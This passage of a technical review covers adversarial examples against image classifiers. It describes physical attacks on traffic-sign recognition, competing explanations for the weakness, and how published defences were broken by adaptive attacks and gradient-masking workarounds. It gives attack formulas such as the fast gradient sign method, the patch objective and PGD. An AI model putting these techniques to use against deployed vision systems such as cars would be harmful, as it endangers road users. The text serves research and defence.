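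The sixth myth was Lipton's point about access. Goodfellow replied that an attacker can train a separate model and rely on inputs that fool it to fool the target too. Papernot and colleagues did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a substitute model as Biggio and colleagues had. With only 800 queries to each service, they made Amazon's classifier misclassify 96.2% of the altered inputs and Google's 88.9%. But the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a large study by Liu and colleagues in which examples often caused an error in another model, but rarely the one the attacker wanted. Biggio and Roli add that "zero-knowledge" is a misnomer for such attacks, because the attacker always knows the task and therefore roughly what data the model learned from.

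Goodfellow's claim that standard ways of preventing overfitting do not solve the problem of adversarial examples has held up. He had tried penalizing large weights, adding noise and averaging several models, and none of these worked. Papernot and colleagues later combined five different types of classifier by majority vote, and adversarial examples made against just one of them still fooled the combination up to 44% of the time.

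The last answer held up least well. Goodfellow wrote that people are clearly not affected by the same kind of adversarial examples, because if they were, the examples made for networks would transfer to people as optical illusions. Three years later he co-authored a paper on altered photographs that could fool people too, according to MIT Technology Review's *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018). People and networks still differ greatly, since people barely notice the usual adversarial change.

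### Printed photographs and stop signs

The longest dispute was over whether such inputs occur in practice. Until 2016, researchers testing attacks on neural networks had fed altered pixel values straight into the model. A camera adds blur, glare and changes of angle, any of which might disrupt a finely tuned pattern of altered pixels.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to an ImageNet classifier. Their simplest attack calculates the slope of the loss for every pixel and moves each pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

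altered image = image + ε × sign(slope of the loss)

With ε at 16 of 255 levels and 102 randomly chosen images, the classifier correctly classified 36.3% of the altered images before they were printed and photographed, and 36.4% afterwards. For the unaltered images, the figures were 85.3% and 79.8%. Printing and photographing the images therefore barely weakened the attack, although nobody had designed it to withstand this. A more refined attack, which takes many small steps towards the least likely label, cut accuracy to 1.0%, but accuracy rose to 60.0% when the images were printed and photographed.

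A car's camera also sees a sign from many distances. In July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported tests on printed stop signs photographed from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The tests used YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a wider scene. YOLO found signs altered with one attack 45% as often as unaltered signs at 0.5 metres, and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. The University of Illinois team concluded that a moving car would read most frames correctly. They wrote that if nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

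Their results were less reassuring than their title. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, and alterations designed to fool a separate classifier sometimes reduced detection more at the longer distance. The condition in their conclusion also soon failed. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the right label. But Athalye then optimised the picture over many random sizes, rotations and shifts at once, and the result fooled the classifier under all of them. This took five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. David Forsyth, the Illinois team's senior member, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

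Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to a real stop sign. They optimised a few black and white stickers to make a classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45", using photographs from different distances and angles and penalising colours a printer can't reproduce. The classifier did so in all 15 stationary test positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video taken from a moving car. However, the attackers had built the classifier themselves and had full access to it, and they cropped every image to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" about 70% of the time and mislabelled it in some way 90% of the time.

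Lu and colleagues objected in October that no car uses a classifier on hand-cropped signs. They ran two standard detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. A detector places its box around the sign imprecisely, so a pattern also has to work when shifted and rescaled inside the box.

### The toaster patch and commercial cars

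Other researchers stopped trying to hide the change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a round, brightly coloured sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster wherever the sticker appears. They looked for the patch p that maximises

average of log P(toaster | image x with p added at location l after transformation t)

where the average runs over many images, locations, sizes and rotations. Because the patch must work on any background, an attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. In the best-known demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it reported a toaster with 99% confidence.

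The patch exploits the fact that a classifier must give one label to a scene that may contain several objects. Brown told Scientific American, in *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, that the patch works by being "very salient". It fooled classifiers far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. It also had some effect on a phone app the team had not trained it against, but only when it filled much of the image. Athalye pointed out in the same article that people would notice a psychedelic road sign and investigate it. Brown and colleagues had already argued that many systems run without anyone checking the inputs, and that people might mistake the sticker for art.

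None of this was evidence of real attacks, and Goodfellow knew of none, according to Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things*. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first success against a commercial product on the road, in which altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four car models by popular brands, using published methods that included Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

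One likely reason is that the cars store a detected sign until they have passed it. An attacker trying to hide a sign must therefore keep it hidden for the whole approach, while one trying to make the car detect a false sign needs to succeed only once. The Illinois team was largely right that cars are harder to fool than classifiers, but wrong to suggest there was no need to worry.

### Surprise and changes of position

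Many of these researchers reported surprise, but few gave up a view they had stated. Kurakin and colleagues were surprised that their attack worked through a camera without adjustment, and Papernot and colleagues were surprised that adversarial examples transferred so well between dissimilar methods. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers and had already argued in 2015 that the problem was general, so the results strengthened his position.

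Three of the Illinois researchers changed their minds about whether a pattern could fool a detector. In October 2017 their team had written, "There is currently no evidence that such patterns exist," and had given "quite good reasons" why they might not. In December *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented such patterns and called their existence surprising. The researchers had optimised a stop sign's surface over frames from 12 videos, and the result fooled two detectors in new videos. The attack was less reliable with printed signs. Two of the three designs fooled a detector only occasionally, and the third worked better but had a much more extreme pattern. The researchers still believed that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers.

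Goodfellow's work on human vision also revised one specific claim. Neither revision amounted to a new view of whether neural networks can learn what a task requires. The psychologist Gary Marcus drew a much broader conclusion from the same experiments and told Scientific American that AI needed a different architecture. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) presents adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that needs "a serious research effort". In October 2019, Nature ran a feature called *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*, whose summary described researchers as "trying to fix the flaws of neural networks".

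## Competing explanations of why tiny changes fool a network

Szegedy and colleagues initially guessed that tiny changes fool deep networks because the networks are extremely non-linear. A non-linear function can change sharply over a short distance, so the space of images might contain rare pockets of wrong labels that a random test image almost never lands in. This would explain why test error was low and random noise was harmless, but not why separately trained networks made the same mistakes or why simple linear classifiers failed too.

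### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, written w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the score becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose no input may change by more than ε. The attacker gains most by raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε. All the contributions then push the same way, and the score rises by

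ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The change to each pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but its effect on the score grows with n.

For example, a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, three for each pixel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file records, a single input moves the score by only 0.00004. When all the changes push the score in the same direction, they move it by about 5.9. When their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. If the score is the lead of "dog" over "ostrich", the aligned changes can turn a lead of 5 into a deficit of 0.9, which cuts the probability of "dog" from 99.3% to 29%. Random noise of the same size leaves it at 99.3%.

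Deep networks are not linear, but their designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. ReLUs pass positive totals on unchanged, and researchers tune networks with S-shaped units to work mostly on the straight middle part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear around a given image and used the slopes of the loss in place of the weights. They called the resulting formula the fast gradient sign method, and Kurakin and colleagues later used it for their simplest attack on printed photographs. The method needs only one pass of backpropagation, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues needed many.

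When the method changed the pixels of MNIST digits by a quarter of the brightness range (ε = 0.25), a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images and a neural network misclassified 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can see a change this large, but they still read the digits easily. Changing the pixels of a photograph by about one grey level was enough to make GoogLeNet mislabel it.

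Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. The attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on the attack's own images cut the rate to 17.9%. This difference follows from the linear explanation, since random noise almost never lines up with the weights. Under the same explanation, attacks transfer between models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights partly lines up with another's.

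The three authors, all at Google, wrote that classifiers with good test-set performance "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". But they saw the flaw as an opportunity to improve training. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, though ordinary training does not require this.

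Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps do so much better than a single large one. If the function were linear, one step would be enough. They also cite Tanay and Griffin, who argued in 2016 that the boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which real images hardly vary, until it runs close to the data. The linear account explains how tiny changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that allow it.

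### Geometry in many dimensions

Another possible explanation is that errors lie close to almost every input simply because the input space has many dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which they could measure this exactly. The classifier has to tell which of two spheres with the same centre an input point lies on.

"Adversarial Spheres" proves a theorem relating the share of a sphere that a classifier gets wrong to the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In many dimensions, almost the whole surface of a sphere lies close to any given equator. So even if all the errors are in a small cap at one pole, the edge of the cap is near almost every other point. For a given share of errors, no other arrangement keeps them further away on average.

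On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, if a classifier gets one point in 1,000 wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error can be at most about 0.14, while two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million raises that limit only to about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues found that networks with error rates below one in 10 million still had errors close to most points. They found these errors even when they searched only on the sphere itself, so the errors were not confined to unnatural inputs.

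The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. In response, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) described a different method that made almost no errors on the same task, with or without an attacker, after training on a modest amount of data. The method used the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost exactly r√2 apart, so the distances between points reveal the radius. The task was therefore not inherently hard, although standard networks struggled with it.

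Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved more generally that if a class takes up enough of the space, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary, whatever its shape. They proved this for spheres and then turned to images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Natural photographs probably do not meet the condition. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072, so they fill a tiny part of the space. A limit that held for every possible classifier of photographs would also apply to human vision, which copes with these changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sphere results as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

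### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks make these errors because they have learned something true about the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

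average of y · f(x) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if this holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Useful features that fail under attack are called non-robust. Ilyas explained in Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels, while a very faint pattern that indicates the class is easy to hide or replace with another class's pattern. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because both lower the loss.

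To test the idea, the team trained an ordinary network and then used it to build a new training set. They chose a new label for each training image, altered the image slightly until the network gave that label, and stored the result under the new label. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled "dog". They then trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

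| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each old class given one fixed new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed labels make the strictest test because, if every cat in the set has the label "dog", a network that learns what people see will label real cats as dogs and score close to zero. The fresh network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the invisible alterations that was useful on real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

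Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, one trained on images altered to fool it. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same outputs in that network's second-to-last layer. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures showed some resistance to attack. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, this resistance was limited. With changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, the new network classified 42.2% of images correctly, against 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8/255 it classified only 2.0% correctly, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

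On this account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks that learn from the same kind of data pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled dataset made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from the dataset.

### The debate in Distill

The online journal Distill published other researchers' comments on the paper, and the team answered them in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*.

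Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A network trained on them, with the new labels, learned nothing that worked on normal images. These examples were bugs in one network. The original team agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to rule them out, although their paper's title suggests otherwise. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on useful but fragile features.

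Gabriel Goh pointed out a possible leak in the set with random labels. Visible features in that set start out unrelated to the labels, so a small alteration towards "dog" might add a trace of real dog features that a new network could amplify. The team accepted this, and had designed the set with fixed labels partly to deal with it. In the fixed-label set, the visible features point firmly to the wrong class, and a small alteration cannot reverse them.

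Eric Wallace raised a more basic objection by showing that networks can also learn from wrongly labelled data that contain no adversarial alterations. The wrong labels come from another network, so they carry information about what that network has learned. If it labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues had merely copied knowledge from one network to another. They replied that the copying was their point, since it could work only if the alterations changed features that help to classify real images.

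That reply is convincing because the experiment shows that some adversarial changes carry real information about the classes. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the vulnerability comes from such features.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

If fragile features are useful, giving them up should make a network less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues argued this in 2018 using an artificial task with one strong cue and many faint ones. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the strong cue matches it 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint cues, each of which averages 0.03 in the direction of the label, with a random spread (standard deviation) of 1. Averaging the faint cues cuts the spread to 0.01, so the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each cue by 0.06 can make that sign wrong about 99.9% of the time, but cannot reverse the strong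 cue. A network that relies only on the strong cue therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but gives up the 99.9% accuracy that the faint cues allow on unaltered inputs.

Adversarial training causes a similar loss of accuracy on real images. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the loss is "not necessarily a bad thing", because the lower figure may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network performs if people expect it to recognise images as they do. Oscar Deniz, of the University of Castilla-La Mancha, disagreed about the cause and told the magazine that he blamed today's machine learning methods, not the data.

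Making a network more robust does not always make it less accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit-recognition network's ordinary error rate from 0.94% to 0.84% by training it on adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the one that is both accurate and robust.

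### Tests on people

Experiments can test whether a feature is invisible to people. In a 2018 study, Elsayed, Goodfellow and colleagues misled people by showing them altered photographs very briefly. People are much easier to mislead this way than when they can look at a photograph for a long time, as they usually can in such comparisons.

In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images made with several methods and asked which label from a list a computer would choose. People guessed the network's answer at rates well above chance. They were predicting a machine's mistake, not making it, but they could evidently see something in many of the images that suggested the wrong label. Zhou and Firestone proposed that people can distinguish between what an image looks like and what it is, as when a cloud looks like a dog, and that nobody had trained networks to do this. This may explain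 errors on images with visible patterns better than errors caused by the faintest changes.

### More features than dimensions

A newer proposal concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer with n units describes each image by n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Many researchers who study the inside of networks treat each feature as a direction in this space. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than n features if few of them are active at the same time. This is called superposition.

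Features interfere with each other when their directions are not at right angles. If five features share two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72° apart, then activating one with strength 1 makes each of its neighbours appear active with strength 0.31. A network can learn to ignore small false signals like these. An attacker can overcome this defence by slightly activating many features that all interfere with the same target, so that the false signals add up, much as small pixel changes do in the linear account.

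Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, but were "hesitant to speculate" about how far this explains such examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition might be the main cause. In their small networks, which compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, more superposition led to more vulnerability, except when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

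In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. The autoencoder made smaller errors on more robust classifiers, which suggests that these classifiers store fewer overlapping features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that this measure differs from the one used in the small networks.

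Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by training networks on an artificial task with a known right answer and varying the width of one layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a narrower layer, the attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction the researchers had calculated from the interference between features. If the classes' inputs varied independently, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Strong correlations between the inputs led the networks to the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

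The same team then studied image classifiers with ten classes. They measured how an attack affected the classes not involved in it, and compared this with the effects expected from interference in the last layer. The correlation was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. Interference between classes therefore explains little about attacks on a network whose last layer has enough dimensions, although features may still interfere in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

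Stevinson and colleagues differ from Ilyas and colleagues in holding that a feature's robustness depends on how the network stores it, as well as on the data and on which changes count as small. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. In a small network with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 non-robust ones, which left fewer features to overlap. But this result follows almost directly from the set-up. Elimadi chose by hand which features were robust, with values of up to 6 for robust features and 0.2 for the others. The attack could change an input by roughly 1 in total, enough to swamp any non-robust feature.

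### Class regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues also take a geometric approach, but they measure the network instead of the data. They use gradient ascent, starting from random noise, to sample from the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples vary in.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region for a class extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. Most of the samples looked like noise, as did many of the images Nguyen and colleagues made. A region that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every image, so a picture of a dog is usually close to the region for "cat". In a simplified model, the squared distance between a random image and the region fell from about 500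 to about 50 as the region's dimensions increased from a few to all of those available.

The researchers then compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had class regions with fewer dimensions, though the most robust still had about 250 dimensions. Samples from a few of their classes with the fewest dimensions began to look like horses, dogs and deer. The correlation between robustness and fewer dimensions fits the account, but adversarial training pushes class regions away from images of other classes, so it could reduce the number of dimensions as a side effect of making the network robust. Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

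### Separating bugs from features

Crawford and colleagues tested how many adversarial examples are bugs in one network and how many use features of the data. For each network, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting values. They count an altered image as using features that all five networks learned from the data if it also changes the other four networks' answers, and as a bug if it hardly changes them.

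On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful attacks that hardly affected the other networks fell as the changes grew, from 64.3% for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues thus fits the larger changes that researchers commonly use in tests, while Nakkiran's bugs account for most of the smallest ones.

Bugs were also easier to disrupt. After small random rotations, crops and colour changes, the network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of a set of adversarial images designed not to transfer, while standard adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. A training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights removed many of the bugs but left the network's features as fragile as before.

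However, this test cannot distinguish fragile features from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues showed that networks trained on similar data can arrange their features in the same way and so share interference. An attack that exploits this interference would also change the answers of all five networks, so Crawford and colleagues would count it as using features of the data.

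## Defences: most were broken, two kinds held in part

Researchers tried to remove the weakness long before they agreed on its cause. Most published defences looked effective at first but failed once someone designed an attack for them. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing have survived repeated testing, but each protects only some images, and only against small changes.

### Why a defence is hard to test

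Researchers usually measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given limit on perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A robust accuracy of 60% means that the attacks tried so far have failed on 60% of the images, but a better attack might succeed on all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a single working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists.

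Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the network is as easy to fool as before. This is called gradient masking, and it had already made some neural networks look safe in the PDF experiments of 2013. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A very small change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. But a change of a few brightness levels can still move many pixels to the next tenth and cause errors. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then put it back to check the result. An attack designed around a defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

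### Defensive distillation

In 2016 one of the most promising defences was defensive distillation, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues. It uses one network to relabel the training images with probabilities, so a handwritten 7 might get the label "80% seven, 20% one". A second network of the same size then learns from these softer labels. This was meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the network's blind spots. During training, softmax divides every total by a constant T, called the temperature, often 100. When the finished network classifies new images, T goes back to 1.

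The designers of defensive distillation reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) added that it also resisted the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner) broke it with a slightly modified version of a standard attack. By changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, the attack made a distilled network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of digits. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also by Carlini and Wagner, presented three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image, and explained why most earlier attacks had failed.

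Because softmax divides the totals by T, set to 100 during training, the network learns to produce totals about 100 times larger. If the correct class would normally lead another class by 5, it leads by 500 in the distilled network. Once T returns to 1, the other class has a probability of about 10^−217. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds both this probability and the slope to zero. The older attacks failed because they had no slope to follow, although the adversarial examples were still there. Dividing the totals by T again was enough to make the search method of Szegedy and colleagues work. This did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. In their measurements, fooling a distilled digit network took a change only about a quarter larger than fooling an ordinary one.

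Attempts to detect adversarial examples did no better. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks showing that combinations of weak defences were hardly stronger than their individual components.

### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues next examined nine defences from papers accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their designers argued that the defences would hold even if the attacker had full access to the network, though none offered a proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, which took three forms.

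Some defences included a step with no usable slope, such as a filter that cleans up the image. Athalye and colleagues ran the filter when classifying the image but calculated the slope as if the filter did nothing, which was a reasonable approximation because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. Other defences altered each image at random, so that the slope differed every time. The attackers averaged the slope over many random alterations, as Athalye had done to make a picture fool a classifier at any angle. A third group passed the image through so many repeated calculations that the slope became too small or too large to use. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the repeated calculations.

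Four of the seven defences, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh, a defence for digits, kept 55%. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for gradient masking that readers can apply to published results. An attack with many small steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker with full access to the model should do better than one without. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Attacks should succeed more often when larger changes to the input are allowed, and should always succeed when there is no limit. If the results fail one of these checks, the attack is probably failing for a technical reason.

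Testing improved quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no one tested defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although most had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but did so before knowing which would fail. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

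One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and its slope at any single point is useless to an attacker. The designers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined this with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 attack steps using this average, robust accuracy was 0.16%, worse than with adversarial training alone.

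Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's class scores shifted too much. Its designers had found that this could detect existing attacks, because some produced images very close to the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer, and others produced images with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by picking an ordinary image of another class and altering the image under attack until its scores were nearly the same. This reduced the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to zero.

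A third defence used so much randomness that the network misclassified the same unaltered image 5–10% of the time. An attacker could keep sending the image until the network made a mistake.

No single method would have defeated all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one, although the techniques needed to do better already existed.

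### Sabre, 2024

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre, which filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

Carlini (2024) argues in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that some of the results reported for one defence were impossible. Its reported accuracy was about 93% even when an attacker could change each pixel by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. On a speech task, reported accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under one. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 a checklist of good practice and a screenshot of the results, and it identified both problems.

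Sabre appeared robust because of an error in the test code. Its filter had a usable gradient, but the code replaced that with the gradient of a filter that leaves its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had invented this substitution to get around gradient masking, but in this test it caused the masking. Carlini removed the substitution by changing one line of code, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

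Sabre's designers then revised the code three times. The second and third versions rounded the images, which flattened or reversed the slopes. Again, a one-line change for each version cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Against the fourth version, the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reasoned that steps in the opposite direction should lower accuracy, so he put a minus sign in front of the step size. Accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

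He demonstrated what appears to be the same break that year in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk meant as a warning to AI alignment researchers. The network classified 92% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy under attack was 5% after the one-character change to the test. This account of Sabre comes only from Carlini, but he prints every changed line, so others can check it.

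### Adversarial training

The stronger of the two defences that did not mask gradients in 2018 came from a team at MIT. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained networks on images altered in a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began instead by stating what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

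Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed changes. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as high as possible. In the outer part, the defender looks for parameters that keep even this worst loss low. If the worst loss is close to zero for every image, no allowed change can fool the network.

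To approximate the inner maximum, the team used projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the image.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has gone beyond the limit back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

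For CIFAR-10 the limit was 8 levels, and the attack used during training took seven steps of 2 levels each. A pixel value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 117 and the slope points upwards at every step, it moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then stops at 128 because a full step to 129 would exceed the limit.

Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the computer runs PGD against the current network, then uses the altered images with their correct labels to take one gradient descent step on the parameters. Danskin's theorem implies that this step lowers the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss still fell steadily.

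The method depends on PGD coming close to the worst allowed change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at changes that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

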